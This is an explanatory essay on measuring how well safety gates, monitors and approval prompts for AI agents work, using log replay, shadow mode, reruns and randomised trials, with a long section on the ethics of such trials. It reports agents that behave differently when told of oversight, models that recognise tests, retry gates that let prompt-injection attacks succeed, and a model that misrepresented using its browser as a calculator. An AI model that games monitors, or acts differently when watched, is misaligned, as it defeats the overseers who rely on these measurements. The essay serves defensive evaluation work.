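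Lee and colleagues show that comparing alerts that staff reviewed with those they didn't, at the same risk level, works if the time an alert arrives is unrelated to how harmful it would be. This condition can easily fail for agents. During an outage, developers may run many risky repairs at once, so alerts pile up when each one is most dangerous and least likely to be reviewed. Unreviewed alerts would then lead to more harm even if review achieved nothing. Comparing queues avoids this problem because alerts were assigned to queues at random, whatever the time of day.

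More randomness gives a more precise estimate but sends fewer of the riskiest cases to the fast queue. Lee and colleagues calculate the best compromise for a given level of targeting. They tested their designs on data from 2,317 people in a US county's housing programme, and the designs gave strong priority to people in need with only a modest loss of precision. The outcomes were simulated, so the test shows how the method performs when its assumptions hold, not whether housing helped.

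The method treats a case as either reviewed or not, regardless of when the review happened, and this assumption suits agents badly. It may be a reasonable simplification for a person waiting months for housing. But an alert about an agent that is copying customer records loses much of its value within minutes, so fast and slow reviews are different treatments. If the agent has to wait for the answer, the slow queue can also cause harm by delaying a repair. The company can still compare total harm between the two queues without dividing by anything. That comparison includes the effects of delay and measures what the company gains by moving an alert up the queue.

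## Replaying logs under a different control

A company considering a stricter control has no records of sessions run under it, but it usually has records of sessions run without it. If those records include every command and its risk score, the company can work out which commands the stricter control would have blocked. Replaying logs this way is inexpensive and puts no user at risk, but it shows only part of what the control would do. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain which part, and they tested their answers on about 49,000 agent sessions in simulated environments.

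### A session with four steps

Zhao and colleagues use an invented session in which a monitor gave the agent's four steps risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The existing gate let every step run. The proposed gate would block any step that scores above 0.94. Both gates allow the first two steps, so the log shows what would have happened under the proposed gate up to that point. At the third step, the proposed gate would block a command that actually ran.

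A stopping gate ends the session. If it acts after the second step, the third and fourth steps never happen, so it would have prevented any damage done in those steps but not damage done in the second. A retry gate refuses the command and lets the agent try something else. The original log contains no refusal, so it doesn't show what the agent would have tried after one.

Every logged session therefore falls into one of three groups:

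| Under the proposed gate, the session | Example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is unchanged | All four scores are below 0.94 | The log |
| Stops | The third step scores 0.97, and the gate ends the session | The log up to the stop, plus an assumption about what follows |
| Continues differently | The third step scores 0.97, and the agent may retry | New runs, or a range of possible answers |

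The share of sessions with harm under the new gate is

(U + S + C) / N,

where N is the number of sessions, and U, S and C are the numbers of harmful sessions in the three groups. For a stopping gate, C is zero.

S also depends on the assumption that a stopped session causes no later harm, since Zhao and colleagues count only the harm that happened before the stop. In live use, a half-finished migration might leave customers without service, or a developer might cause harm by finishing the job by hand. In one log of 1,000 sessions, replay gave a harm rate of 0.039 under a stopping gate, but the gate would have stopped another 372 sessions before any harm. If one in six of those led to harm anyway, the rate would be about 0.10.

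### Two assumptions about the agent and its surroundings

Replay assumes that the model, the tools and the users will be the same when the company installs the gate as when it recorded the log. It also assumes that the agent will behave as before until the gate first blocks something.

When both assumptions hold, replay predicts stopping gates well. In the example above, the harm rate in 1,000 live sessions was 0.030, compared with the predicted 0.039. In a simulated airline booking service, the rates were 0.462 live and 0.463 in replay. But these were easy tests, because Zhao and colleagues kept the agent, tasks and tools the same and did not tell the agent about the gate. In the airline test, they also counted any difference of up to 0.03 as a match, although the gate's effect was only about 0.05.

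The first assumption is hard to meet when vendors replace models every few months. Zhao and colleagues replayed the inputs from 99 logged sessions, and the old model reproduced every session while a new model reproduced none. A company that plans to introduce a stricter gate and a new model in the same month can therefore learn little from its old logs about their combined effect. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a simulator on the logged sessions and letting the new model act inside it, though the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

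### Running a control silently

A company can create a suitable log by running the new control without enforcing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this shadow mode, in which the new system records what it would have done while the existing one still makes the decisions. It recommends using shadow mode before a limited live test.

In shadow mode, a company can learn how many commands the control would block each day and how many reviewers the company would need. It can also compare several cut-offs using the same sessions. Because the flagged commands still run, the company can see their consequences, which is not possible for the requests that OpenAI's reviewer denied.

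The log should come from the most permissive gate that the company considers safe. A log from a strict gate doesn't show what would have happened if the blocked commands had run, so it can't be used to evaluate a looser gate.

Shadow mode works for automated reviewers but not for manual approval. An approval prompt interrupts the developer even when the agent ignores the answer, and a developer who discovers that the answers have no effect will probably stop reading the prompts.

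### Recording when the harm happened

Many logs record only whether a session ended in harm. This isn't enough to tell whether the new gate would have prevented the harm, because the harm could have come before or after the point where the gate would have stopped the session.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the timing of harm out of the log, using 300 sessions and a stopping gate. When the log recorded harm at each step, 12 sessions counted as harmful under the gate, and they could certify with 95% confidence that the harm rate was at most 0.064. Without the timing, a cautious analyst has to assume that the harm in every stopped session came before the stop. That assumption raises the number of sessions counted as harmful to 37 and the upper bound on the harm rate to 0.159.

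In the log of 1,000 sessions, the ceilings were 0.051 with the timing and 0.111 without it. More data would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but would not solve this problem, because the analyst would still have to count the same share of sessions as harmful.

A company can leave some fields out of its logs if it can reconstruct them later. Zhao and colleagues recomputed all 3,589 risk scores in one log by rerunning the monitor. In the airline environment, they recovered the timing of harm in all 1,200 sessions by applying a fixed rule checker to the recorded actions. A rule checker would not work for harm that only a customer could report.

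Rerunning part of a session requires much more information. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) checks agent records against six preconditions for replay, including the permissions in force at the time and a way to re-create the environment and any side effects. The paper's own record format has no dedicated field for re-creating the environment.

### What agents do after a refusal

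Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that logs recorded without blocking cannot show how well a blocking gate will work. The proof compares two systems with identical logs and risk scores. After the gate refuses an action, one system ends safely and the other proposes a new violation. Someone with only the logs can't tell which system they have, however many sessions they collect.

Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks that contained prompt injection attacks, with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 only when it was on. With a more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. A replay of the ungated sessions that treats each block as the end of the session can only remove harm, so it would miss the 5 and 22 attacks that succeeded only with a gate on. Ray takes these as proof that the gates caused some attacks to succeed. Some may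 be due to chance, since an agent can act differently when it repeats a task. Repeating the ungated runs would show how often that happens.

The wording of a refusal can also affect what an agent does next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks an agent's actions against formal rules in simulated customer service. Agents recovered from 48 refusals when they were told which rule they had broken and given a hint, compared with 34 when they were told only that the action had not run. They also repeated blocked actions less often when given the explanation. Four of the five models completed more tasks with it, but the largest completed fewer (71.2%, against 75.9% without it).

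In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested the effect of an intervention's content separately from the effect of the interruption. They randomly gave a coding agent a specific instruction at a risky moment, generic advice to review its work at the same kind of moment, or nothing. On the 14 tasks where the instructions applied, the agent succeeded in 61% of attempts with the specific instruction, 36% with the generic advice and 39% with neither. The 25-point difference between the two messages is imprecise (95% confidence interval 7 to 46), and the study measured task success, not harm. Still, to predict a retry gate's effect, a company should test it with the exact message that agents will receive.

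### Bounds and reruns for two retry gates

An analyst can calculate the best and worst cases without knowing how an agent reacts to refusals. Zhao and colleagues did this for two retry gates, using 7,200 logged sessions of an agent working on a command line in a sandbox. They counted harm when the agent ran a command that broke the sandbox's rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside the work area. This happened in 34% of sessions without a gate.

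Gate 2, the stricter one, would have left 4,271 sessions unchanged, and 387 of those were harmful. In another 92 sessions, it would have blocked only the final step, leaving the agent no chance to retry, and 23 of those sessions were already harmful. The other 2,837 would have continued differently. If all of them ended in harm, the rate would be

(387 + 23 + 2,837) / 7,200 = 0.451.

If the agent did nothing harmful after the first block, only harm before it would count, and the rate would be 0.100. This range does not rule out that gate 2 increases harm.

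Zhao and colleagues had saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring step, which let them narrow the range. They restored the copy from just before each session's first block, refused the command and let the agent continue under the gate. Of the 2,837 sessions, 730 ended in harm, which gives (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 0.158. They fixed their predictions for both gates before looking at the results of live runs, which were complete new sandbox sessions with the gate on.

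| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one block | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 0.244–0.345 | 0.100–0.451 |
| Harm rate, with reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate, live | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Decision at a ceiling of 0.25 | Decline | Approve |

The researchers decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that harm was at most 0.25 and task success was at least 0.37. Both harm ranges from the log include 0.25, so the log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. After the reruns were added, gate 2 passed, with harm at most 0.166 and success at least 0.389, and gate 1 failed. The live runs led to the same decisions.

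A simpler method, which treats every refusal as the end of the session, gives gate 1 an estimated harm rate of 0.2445, just under the ceiling. A company that relied on this estimate would have mistakenly approved the gate, which had a live harm rate of 0.288.

The ceiling tests whether the remaining harm is acceptable, not whether the gate reduces harm. Compared with the sessions without a gate, gate 1 reduced harm by about 16% and gate 2 by about 52%, so a company might still prefer gate 1 to no gate.

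The reruns took 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live on all the tasks. If the company also had to create the log, the figure would be 66%. In all four such comparisons, including two in other settings, the live harm rate was 0.001 to 0.008 higher than predicted. The difference could be chance, but a company whose estimate is very close to its ceiling should allow for it.

### Restarting a session fairly

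A rerun is informative only if the agent finds what it would have found in the original session. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over a workspace from a first. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of live handovers, about 11.8% of runs from a saved copy of the workspace, and 17.8% of runs that started the same tasks in a clean workspace.

The choice of sessions can also bias the result. A company might rerun only the sessions that ended badly, with the new control switched on. Some of these would have ended well on a second attempt even without the control, which is another form of regression to the mean. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restarted 62 failed agent runs from a random step, repeating the agent's own action at that step. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of attempts without any correction.

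They therefore compare each correction with a placebo, in which the agent's original action runs again from the same saved state. Suppose a company reruns 100 harmful sessions with a gate and 60 end without harm. If 28 also end without harm when the company reruns them without the gate, the gate accounts for about 32 of the 60. Zhao and colleagues avoided this bias by rerunning every session the gate would have changed, including the harmless ones.

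Hindsight can also make a reviewer look better. Canale and Soulis asked models to correct one action in each failed run. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when it had the full record and was told that the run had failed, but by only 31 points when it followed the same runs step by step without being told the outcome. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. In a replay, an automated reviewer should therefore get only the information it would have had at the time.

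### Agents that know about the gate

Replay assumes that the agent does not anticipate the gate. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by running 400 tasks twice with a stopping gate, once without telling the agent about the gate and once with the gate announced in its instructions. The gate stopped 153 sessions without the announcement and 181 with it, a rise of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). Replaying the logs from the unannounced runs would therefore have predicted too few stops for an agent that knew about the gate. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 sessions in each condition.

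It is unclear why the announcement led to more stops. The agent may have reacted to the idea of oversight, or the extra words may have changed its behaviour for some other reason. A company that plans to tell agents about a gate could do so while the gate is still in shadow mode. The log would then include the agent's reaction to the announcement, but not its reaction to a refusal.

The same problem affects safety tests in general, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In 62% to 76% of samples from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour,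 the model under test also reasoned about how it was being overseen, compared with 0.12% in real use. An experiment that plants dangerous actions in an obviously artificial task may therefore be a poor guide to how often an agent would propose them in real use.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting from real conversations with an existing ChatGPT model. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Graders then counted misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests, and the rate at which models showed signs of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

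When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. In the 13 cases where the method could be compared with OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, while the prompts did so in 7.

The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change, but they were no better overall. It underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

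Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. When the researchers removed those differences from the calculation, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed a mismatch they suspect caused much of the problem.

Agents are harder to simulate because the result of a command depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the agent's tool responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. When that model had the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. This shows the simulation looks realistic, which is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of harm.

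The study varied the model, kept the controls the same, and measured misbehaviour rather than the resulting damage. A company could use the same approach to estimate how often a new model will propose dangerous actions, and so how much a gate could prevent.

### Users, other systems and unrecorded harm

Replay holds people's behaviour fixed, so it can't show whether developers would work around a new control or give the agent riskier tasks because of it. Similarly, the OpenAI study generates only one new reply, so it may miss how users would adapt to the new model over a longer conversation.

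A block can also affect people and systems that the log doesn't cover. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an airline agent that tried to make a booking the customer had confirmed, but failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking the customer, and the gate blocked the second attempt because the confirmation covered only the first. The agent then passed the customer to a human colleague. An analyst replaying a log recorded without the gate could tell that the gate would block the second attempt, but not how long the customer would wait or how much work the colleague would have to do.

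Saved states have similar gaps, since a company can restore a sandbox but not a supplier's database. Replaying each session separately also misses how sessions on a shared live system affect one another.

A replay cannot detect harm that nobody recorded, even if the log lists every command. If the company never learned that a customer needed a deleted table, the replay will count the deletion as harmless and any gate that blocks it as an interruption to useful work.

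## When it is ethical to withhold or vary a control

Replaying logs puts nobody at risk, but a company has to use a control in live work to learn how people respond to it. In many live trials, some people go without a safeguard that others have.

In a trial large enough to detect that an approval gate halves serious losses, about 47 losses would occur in the group without the gate and 24 in the group with it. The company would then know that the gate works and that giving it to everyone from the start would have prevented about 23 of the 47 losses.

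Some of those losses would fall on customers whose records the agent deleted, or on strangers who had never heard of the company. The company can reply that the result will spare many more people later, but it never asked these people to take a risk for others. Switching the gate on for everyone afterward does not help a customer who has permanently lost ten years of records.

Withholding a gate from some people in a trial deprives them of protection only if the gate works, which the company does not know beforehand. If the gate causes harm, for instance by delaying urgent repairs, the people without it are better off. A company that skips the trial still has to give everyone either an untested gate or no gate, usually without asking them.

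### An alert that seemed harmless

Doctors often miss acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, so many hospitals have added automatic alerts to their electronic records. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When the software detected the condition, it randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. For one group, a pop-up alerted anyone who could order treatment and offered a list of low-risk tests. For the other, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

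Two ethics boards waived patients' consent. They considered the risk minimal, and telling patients in the comparison group about their diagnosis would have spoiled the comparison.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Deaths, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Deaths, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

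The alert in the first row had no clear effect on the main outcome (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died, compared with 33 of 386 without it. Death rates at the teaching hospitals tended to be lower with the alert, so this difference was not visible in the overall death rate.

The researchers examined every death at the two hospitals and found no common cause. Doctors ordered more intravenous fluids after an alert, but this did not explain the deaths. Chance might explain them. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but divided them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative risk of death at the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58 (confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31).

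Later evidence does not suggest that such alerts generally raise or lower patients' risk of death. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 12 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 2,208 patients, found that an alert combined with recommended care changed what doctors did but did not improve patients' outcomes.

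It is unproven that the alert harmed patients at the two hospitals, but its safety had only been assumed. Overall, patients in the comparison group did no worse without a safeguard that many hospitals had already adopted. An approval gate could also fail to reduce harm, since it too interrupts busy people and depends on how they respond.

Wilson points out in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021) that a hospital can switch on an e-alert for everyone without any real oversight, while researchers who want to test it may be unable to get permission.

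### When experts disagree

*Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes clinical equipoise, honest disagreement among experts about which option is better, as the usual ethical standard for a trial. The disagreement has to exist in the field as a whole, so an engineer who feels sure that a gate works can still run the trial if well-informed colleagues doubt it.

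Whether there is equipoise between manual approval and automated review depends on the work. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more planted commands than its paid testers did, but it missed most of the unsafe actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, and nobody has run a trial that measures the harm under each method. Informed people can therefore disagree about which is safer for routine coding. Taking a careful human reviewer away from high-stakes infrastructure would be harder to justify, where Anthropic has advised against using auto mode as a replacement.

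### Developers, customers and strangers

Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, give 15 recommendations for trials that randomise whole groups. They count someone as a participant if any of these is true:

- The researchers intend the treatment for that person.
- The researchers directly alter that person's surroundings as part of the experiment.
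- The researchers interact with that person to collect data.
- The researchers obtain identifiable private information about that person.

If people who get the treatment count as participants, so do their counterparts in the comparison group. Applied to a trial of an approval gate, the guidance gives roughly these answers:

| Who | Status | Whose agreement the trial needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, with or without the gate | Participants | Their own consent, unless an ethics committee waives it |
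| The employer | An organisation that the trial may affect | Permission from a manager with the authority to give it |
| Customers whose records the agent handles | Usually not participants, unless researchers read identifiable records | Usually nobody's |
| Strangers whom the agent may contact | Usually not participants | Usually nobody's |

A manager's permission does not replace the developers' consent. Employees may feel unable to refuse, so the Ottawa Statement recommends asking for their consent without their managers present and not telling managers which employees declined.

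An ethics committee may waive consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. A gate in a shared settings file may meet the feasibility condition, because one developer can't refuse it while the rest of the team uses it. The risk to developers is probably small as long as the researchers keep individual records confidential, since a log that shows who approved a disastrous deletion could end someone's career.

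The guidance works less well for customers. Under it, patients are not participants when a trial only trains their doctors, because each doctor still has a professional duty to act in the patient's interests. A developer usually has no comparable duty to the customers of a car rental company, and if review is automated, there may be no person making the decision.

*Cluster randomised trials of prescribing policy* offers a better model. It discusses a trial that randomises which drugs doctors prescribe by default. The paper treats the affected patients as participants and considers letting them opt out instead of asking each one to opt in. A company could likewise tell business customers about a trial and let them keep their data out of it. It should collect refusals before randomising, so that they can't make the groups differ.

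Strangers can't opt out, because nobody knows who they are until the agent contacts them. The Philadelphia police could not have opted out of receiving a false tip. A company should therefore not increase the risk to strangers for the sake of a trial, even if the guidance does not count them as participants.

### The checklist project that stopped

The Keystone project, the Michigan infection programme that England later copied, covered 103 intensive care units. Its measures included a checklist and instructions to stop colleagues who skipped a step. Weijer and colleagues' 2011 paper reports that infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, but the project had no comparison group.

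An ethics board at Johns Hopkins University had exempted the project from federal research rules. After an anonymous complaint, the US Office for Human Research Protections (2007), which enforces those rules, decided that the project was research on both hospital staff and patients, and that it had lacked proper ethical review and consent. Johns Hopkins suspended the project. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* describes strong protest from people who work on improving hospital care.

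In February 2008 the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) allowed the hospitals to keep using the measures because they had become standard practice there. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent. So the researchers could probably have avoided the dispute with little delay by seeking review first.

The Office for Human Research Protections (July 2008) explained that a hospital is doing research if it starts, alters or controls a programme to answer a research question. Introducing a programme only to improve care is not research, even if someone studies the results.

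Under this test, a company is doing research if it assigns a gate at random, but not if it gives the gate to everyone. The test depends on the company's purpose and not on how dangerous the change is, even though giving everyone an untested gate could do more damage than a small trial.

Ethics committees also apply such rules inconsistently. Weijer and colleagues contrast Keystone with NEXUS, a British trial that tried to reduce unnecessary X-rays in 244 general practices. A committee let the researchers inform the doctors without asking for their consent, and fewer than five of the more than 1,000 doctors complained.

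The US rules in the Keystone case cover research that the health department conducts or supports, so they would not apply to most software companies' trials of their own products. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users rarely know when they are in a test comparing messages. Not telling them may be acceptable when only the wording of a message varies, because the risk is usually low. A company that varies people's protection against serious losses should ask an outside ethics committee to review the plan, even if the law doesn't require it.

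### Longer shifts for trainee doctors

In the duty-hours trials, researchers relaxed an existing safeguard. From 2011, US training rules limited first-year doctors to 16-hour shifts. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes the FIRST trial, which randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes to keep the standard limits or to drop those on shift length and time off between shifts. iCOMPARE was a similar trial in 63 internal medicine programmes. Its protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, says that regulators had set duty hours without evidence on both patient safety and doctors' education.

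The consumer group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association called FIRST highly unethical. Public Citizen's *Letter to OHRP Regarding the FIRST Trial* (2015) cites a study of 2,737 first-year doctors whose odds of a car crash were 2.3 times as high after long shifts (confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3). It argues that there was no equipoise about the doctors' own health, that the risk was well above minimal, and that the researchers needed consent from both doctors and patients. The programme directors had agreed to the trial, but nobody asked the trainees. Northwestern University's ethics board had decided that the trial was not research on human subjects.

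The programmes' accreditor refused to stop the trials, as *Accreditor refuses demands to stop controversial work trials* reports. In March 2016 Public Citizen was still complaining that federal regulators had neither suspended iCOMPARE nor opened an investigation (*Second Follow-up Letter to OHRP Regarding the Unethical iCOMPARE Trial*).

According to NEJM Journal Watch, patient outcomes and trainee satisfaction in FIRST were equivalent under the two schedules. In iCOMPARE, 30-day mortality in the programmes with longer shifts was 12.5%, compared with 12.6% the year before, and met the trial's standard for being no worse than under the usual limits.

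These results do not address the complaint about trainees driving home exhausted. Experts could honestly disagree about which schedule was better for patients, but there was much less doubt about the danger to tired drivers. Public Citizen seems right that the trainees should have had a say. A trial of agent controls could raise the same problem if removing prompts saves developers time but puts customers' data at greater risk. Uncertainty about the overall balance would then not be enough to justify the trial, and the company should also ask whether there is equipoise for the customers.

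### Whether people object to experiments themselves

People may object to even a well-designed trial. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them* (2019) reports 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which was better.

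In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) challenged the statistical analysis. They tested seven of the original nine scenarios with a corrected analysis, and the aversion to experiments disappeared in all seven. In their own research, people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worse of its two policies.

The original comparison could mislead. Suppose 30% of customers object only to manual approval and another 30% object only to automated review. Each policy alone would draw objections from 30% of customers, but a trial that includes both could draw objections from 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves.

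Asking the same person about both policies and the experiment avoids this problem. *Is randomization repugnant?* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five further studies that did so and found that people often disapproved of an experiment despite approving of both policies in it. Some aversion to experiments therefore seems real, though the original studies probably exaggerated it.

Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that organisations with captive audiences, including businesses, often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn what their policies do. This is a good reply to people who object to a trial comparing two controls but would accept either one untested. It does not address a customer's objection to having less protection or to the company keeping the trial secret.

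### Designs that expose fewer people to risk

A company can often learn something useful without leaving anyone unprotected:

| Design | Protection that everyone keeps | What the company does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Compare manual approval with automated review | A reviewer of some kind | Whether either is better than no review |
| Add a new monitor for a random half of teams | All existing controls | Whether the existing controls help |
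| Randomise the order of a rollout | Existing controls until the new one arrives | Long-term effects, once every team has the new control |
| Block risk scores above 60 for some sessions and above 80 for others | Blocks on the highest scores | How much harm the blocks above 80 prevent |
| Always block irreversible actions and vary the rest | Protection against the worst losses | How much harm that protection prevents |

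Adding a control is usually easier to justify than removing one, but it can still cause harm. The kidney alert was added to usual care, and the worrying deaths were among the patients who received the alert.

A random rollout order, as in a stepped-wedge trial, is easiest to defend when the vendor could not have given every customer the control at once. The Ottawa Statement says that a promise to provide the treatment later does not justify depriving people of something effective that they would have had without the trial. A vendor that needs three months to switch its customers over can choose the order at random. But if it already has good evidence that the control works, it should not stretch the rollout to a year to collect more data.

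Varying a cut-off confines the risk to borderline cases. If 2% of actions score between 60 and 80, a trial that varies the cut-off between those scores directly affects only that 2%. Those actions could still cause harm, so the company should first check what kinds of actions fall in that range.

Silent monitoring also needs a limit. In the kidney trial, the software identified the condition in every comparison patient without telling the doctors. A company that runs a monitor silently could record that an agent is about to delete a customer's database and let it happen. It should set a rescue threshold beforehand, such as a risk score of 95, above which the monitor blocks the action in every group. The trial will then show less of the monitor's benefit, but the company will not be allowing a foreseeable disaster in order to collect data.

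### Monitoring, compensation and publication

The people who built a control should not decide alone whether a trial of it remains safe. In the kidney trial, an outside board assessed the data four times, including a formal analysis halfway through recruitment. The guidelines advised stopping for benefit at a p-value of 0.001 or less, and for harm at 0.005 or less, so weaker evidence was enough to stop for harm. Each hospital could also decide for itself to leave the trial.

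However, the board did not analyse the hospitals separately, and the halfway analysis came before the two non-teaching hospitals joined. Checking each of six hospitals against the 0.005 threshold would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time in a single analysis, which seems acceptable if it helps the board notice a problem in one of them. *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results* reports that the experience led Wilson to think that programmes which seem obviously good deserve closer evaluation.

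The board monitoring a trial of agent controls should include people with no financial interest in the vendor and someone who can speak for customers. It should see serious losses in each group as they occur, broken down by type of work and customer, and have the power to stop the trial. The company should write the stopping rules before the trial starts, using a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks of the data.

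The rules should also let the board stop the trial on less evidence if the group taking the new risk appears to be worse off. That group is the people with the gate if the company is adding one, or the people without it if the company is removing one. If a severe loss occurs that the withheld control would probably have prevented, the trial should pause until the board has reviewed the loss.

Fairness calls for compensation, because some people are harmed in producing knowledge that benefits others. Weijer and colleagues say researchers have a duty to compensate people harmed by research. In the trial at the start of this section, nobody could tell which 23 of the 47 losses in the group without the gate would have been prevented by it. The company should therefore compensate customers and outsiders for all 71 serious losses, including the 24 in the group with the gate, without requiring them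 to prove that the trial caused their losses.

The company should register the trial's outcomes and analysis before the trial starts and publish the result whatever it is. Wilson and colleagues registered theirs nearly two years before enrolling the first patient. They then published a result that contradicted their hypothesis, in *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), and made the data public. A vendor has a stronger reason than they did to withhold bad results about a control it sells, so outside researchers should have a contractual right to publish. If a null result stays secret, another company may repeat the trial and expose more people to risk.

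### Controls to keep in every group

On present knowledge, a company should not withhold these protections from anyone in a live trial:

- Blocks on permanently deleting live databases or their backups, and on sending private data outside the company, unless an authorised person has approved the specific action.
- Separate backups that the agent's credentials can't reach.
- Isolation from outside systems when the company tests an agent's ability to attack computers.
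- Logs of the agent's actions and a reliable way to stop it.
- Any control that the law or a customer's contract requires.

Without the first three controls, an agent could cause losses that nobody can reverse, often to people who never agreed to the risk. Few informed engineers would argue that customers are better off without these controls. The trial also requires logs and a way to stop the agent, so that a monitoring board can see harm and end it.

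The kidney alert could help only if doctors responded well, though it too had seemed obviously beneficial. Withholding the credentials to delete a backup stops an agent from using them even if nobody is paying attention, so the case for that restriction depends much less on guesses about human behaviour. The restriction still fails if the company configures it badly, as Anthropic did with the internet access in its cybersecurity tests.

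Approval prompts for reversible actions are better candidates for withholding. People approve nearly all of them, and the prompts cause delay and may encourage users to switch off stronger protections. If the agent makes a mistake, the team can restore the lost work. A company could reasonably remove these prompts for a random half of its consenting developers while keeping the protections above for everyone.

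Even essential protections can vary in form. Developers may disable a sandbox that blocks ordinary software builds, so a company could randomly assign them one of two versions, both of which keep live customer data out of the agent's reach, and compare how often they turn each one off.
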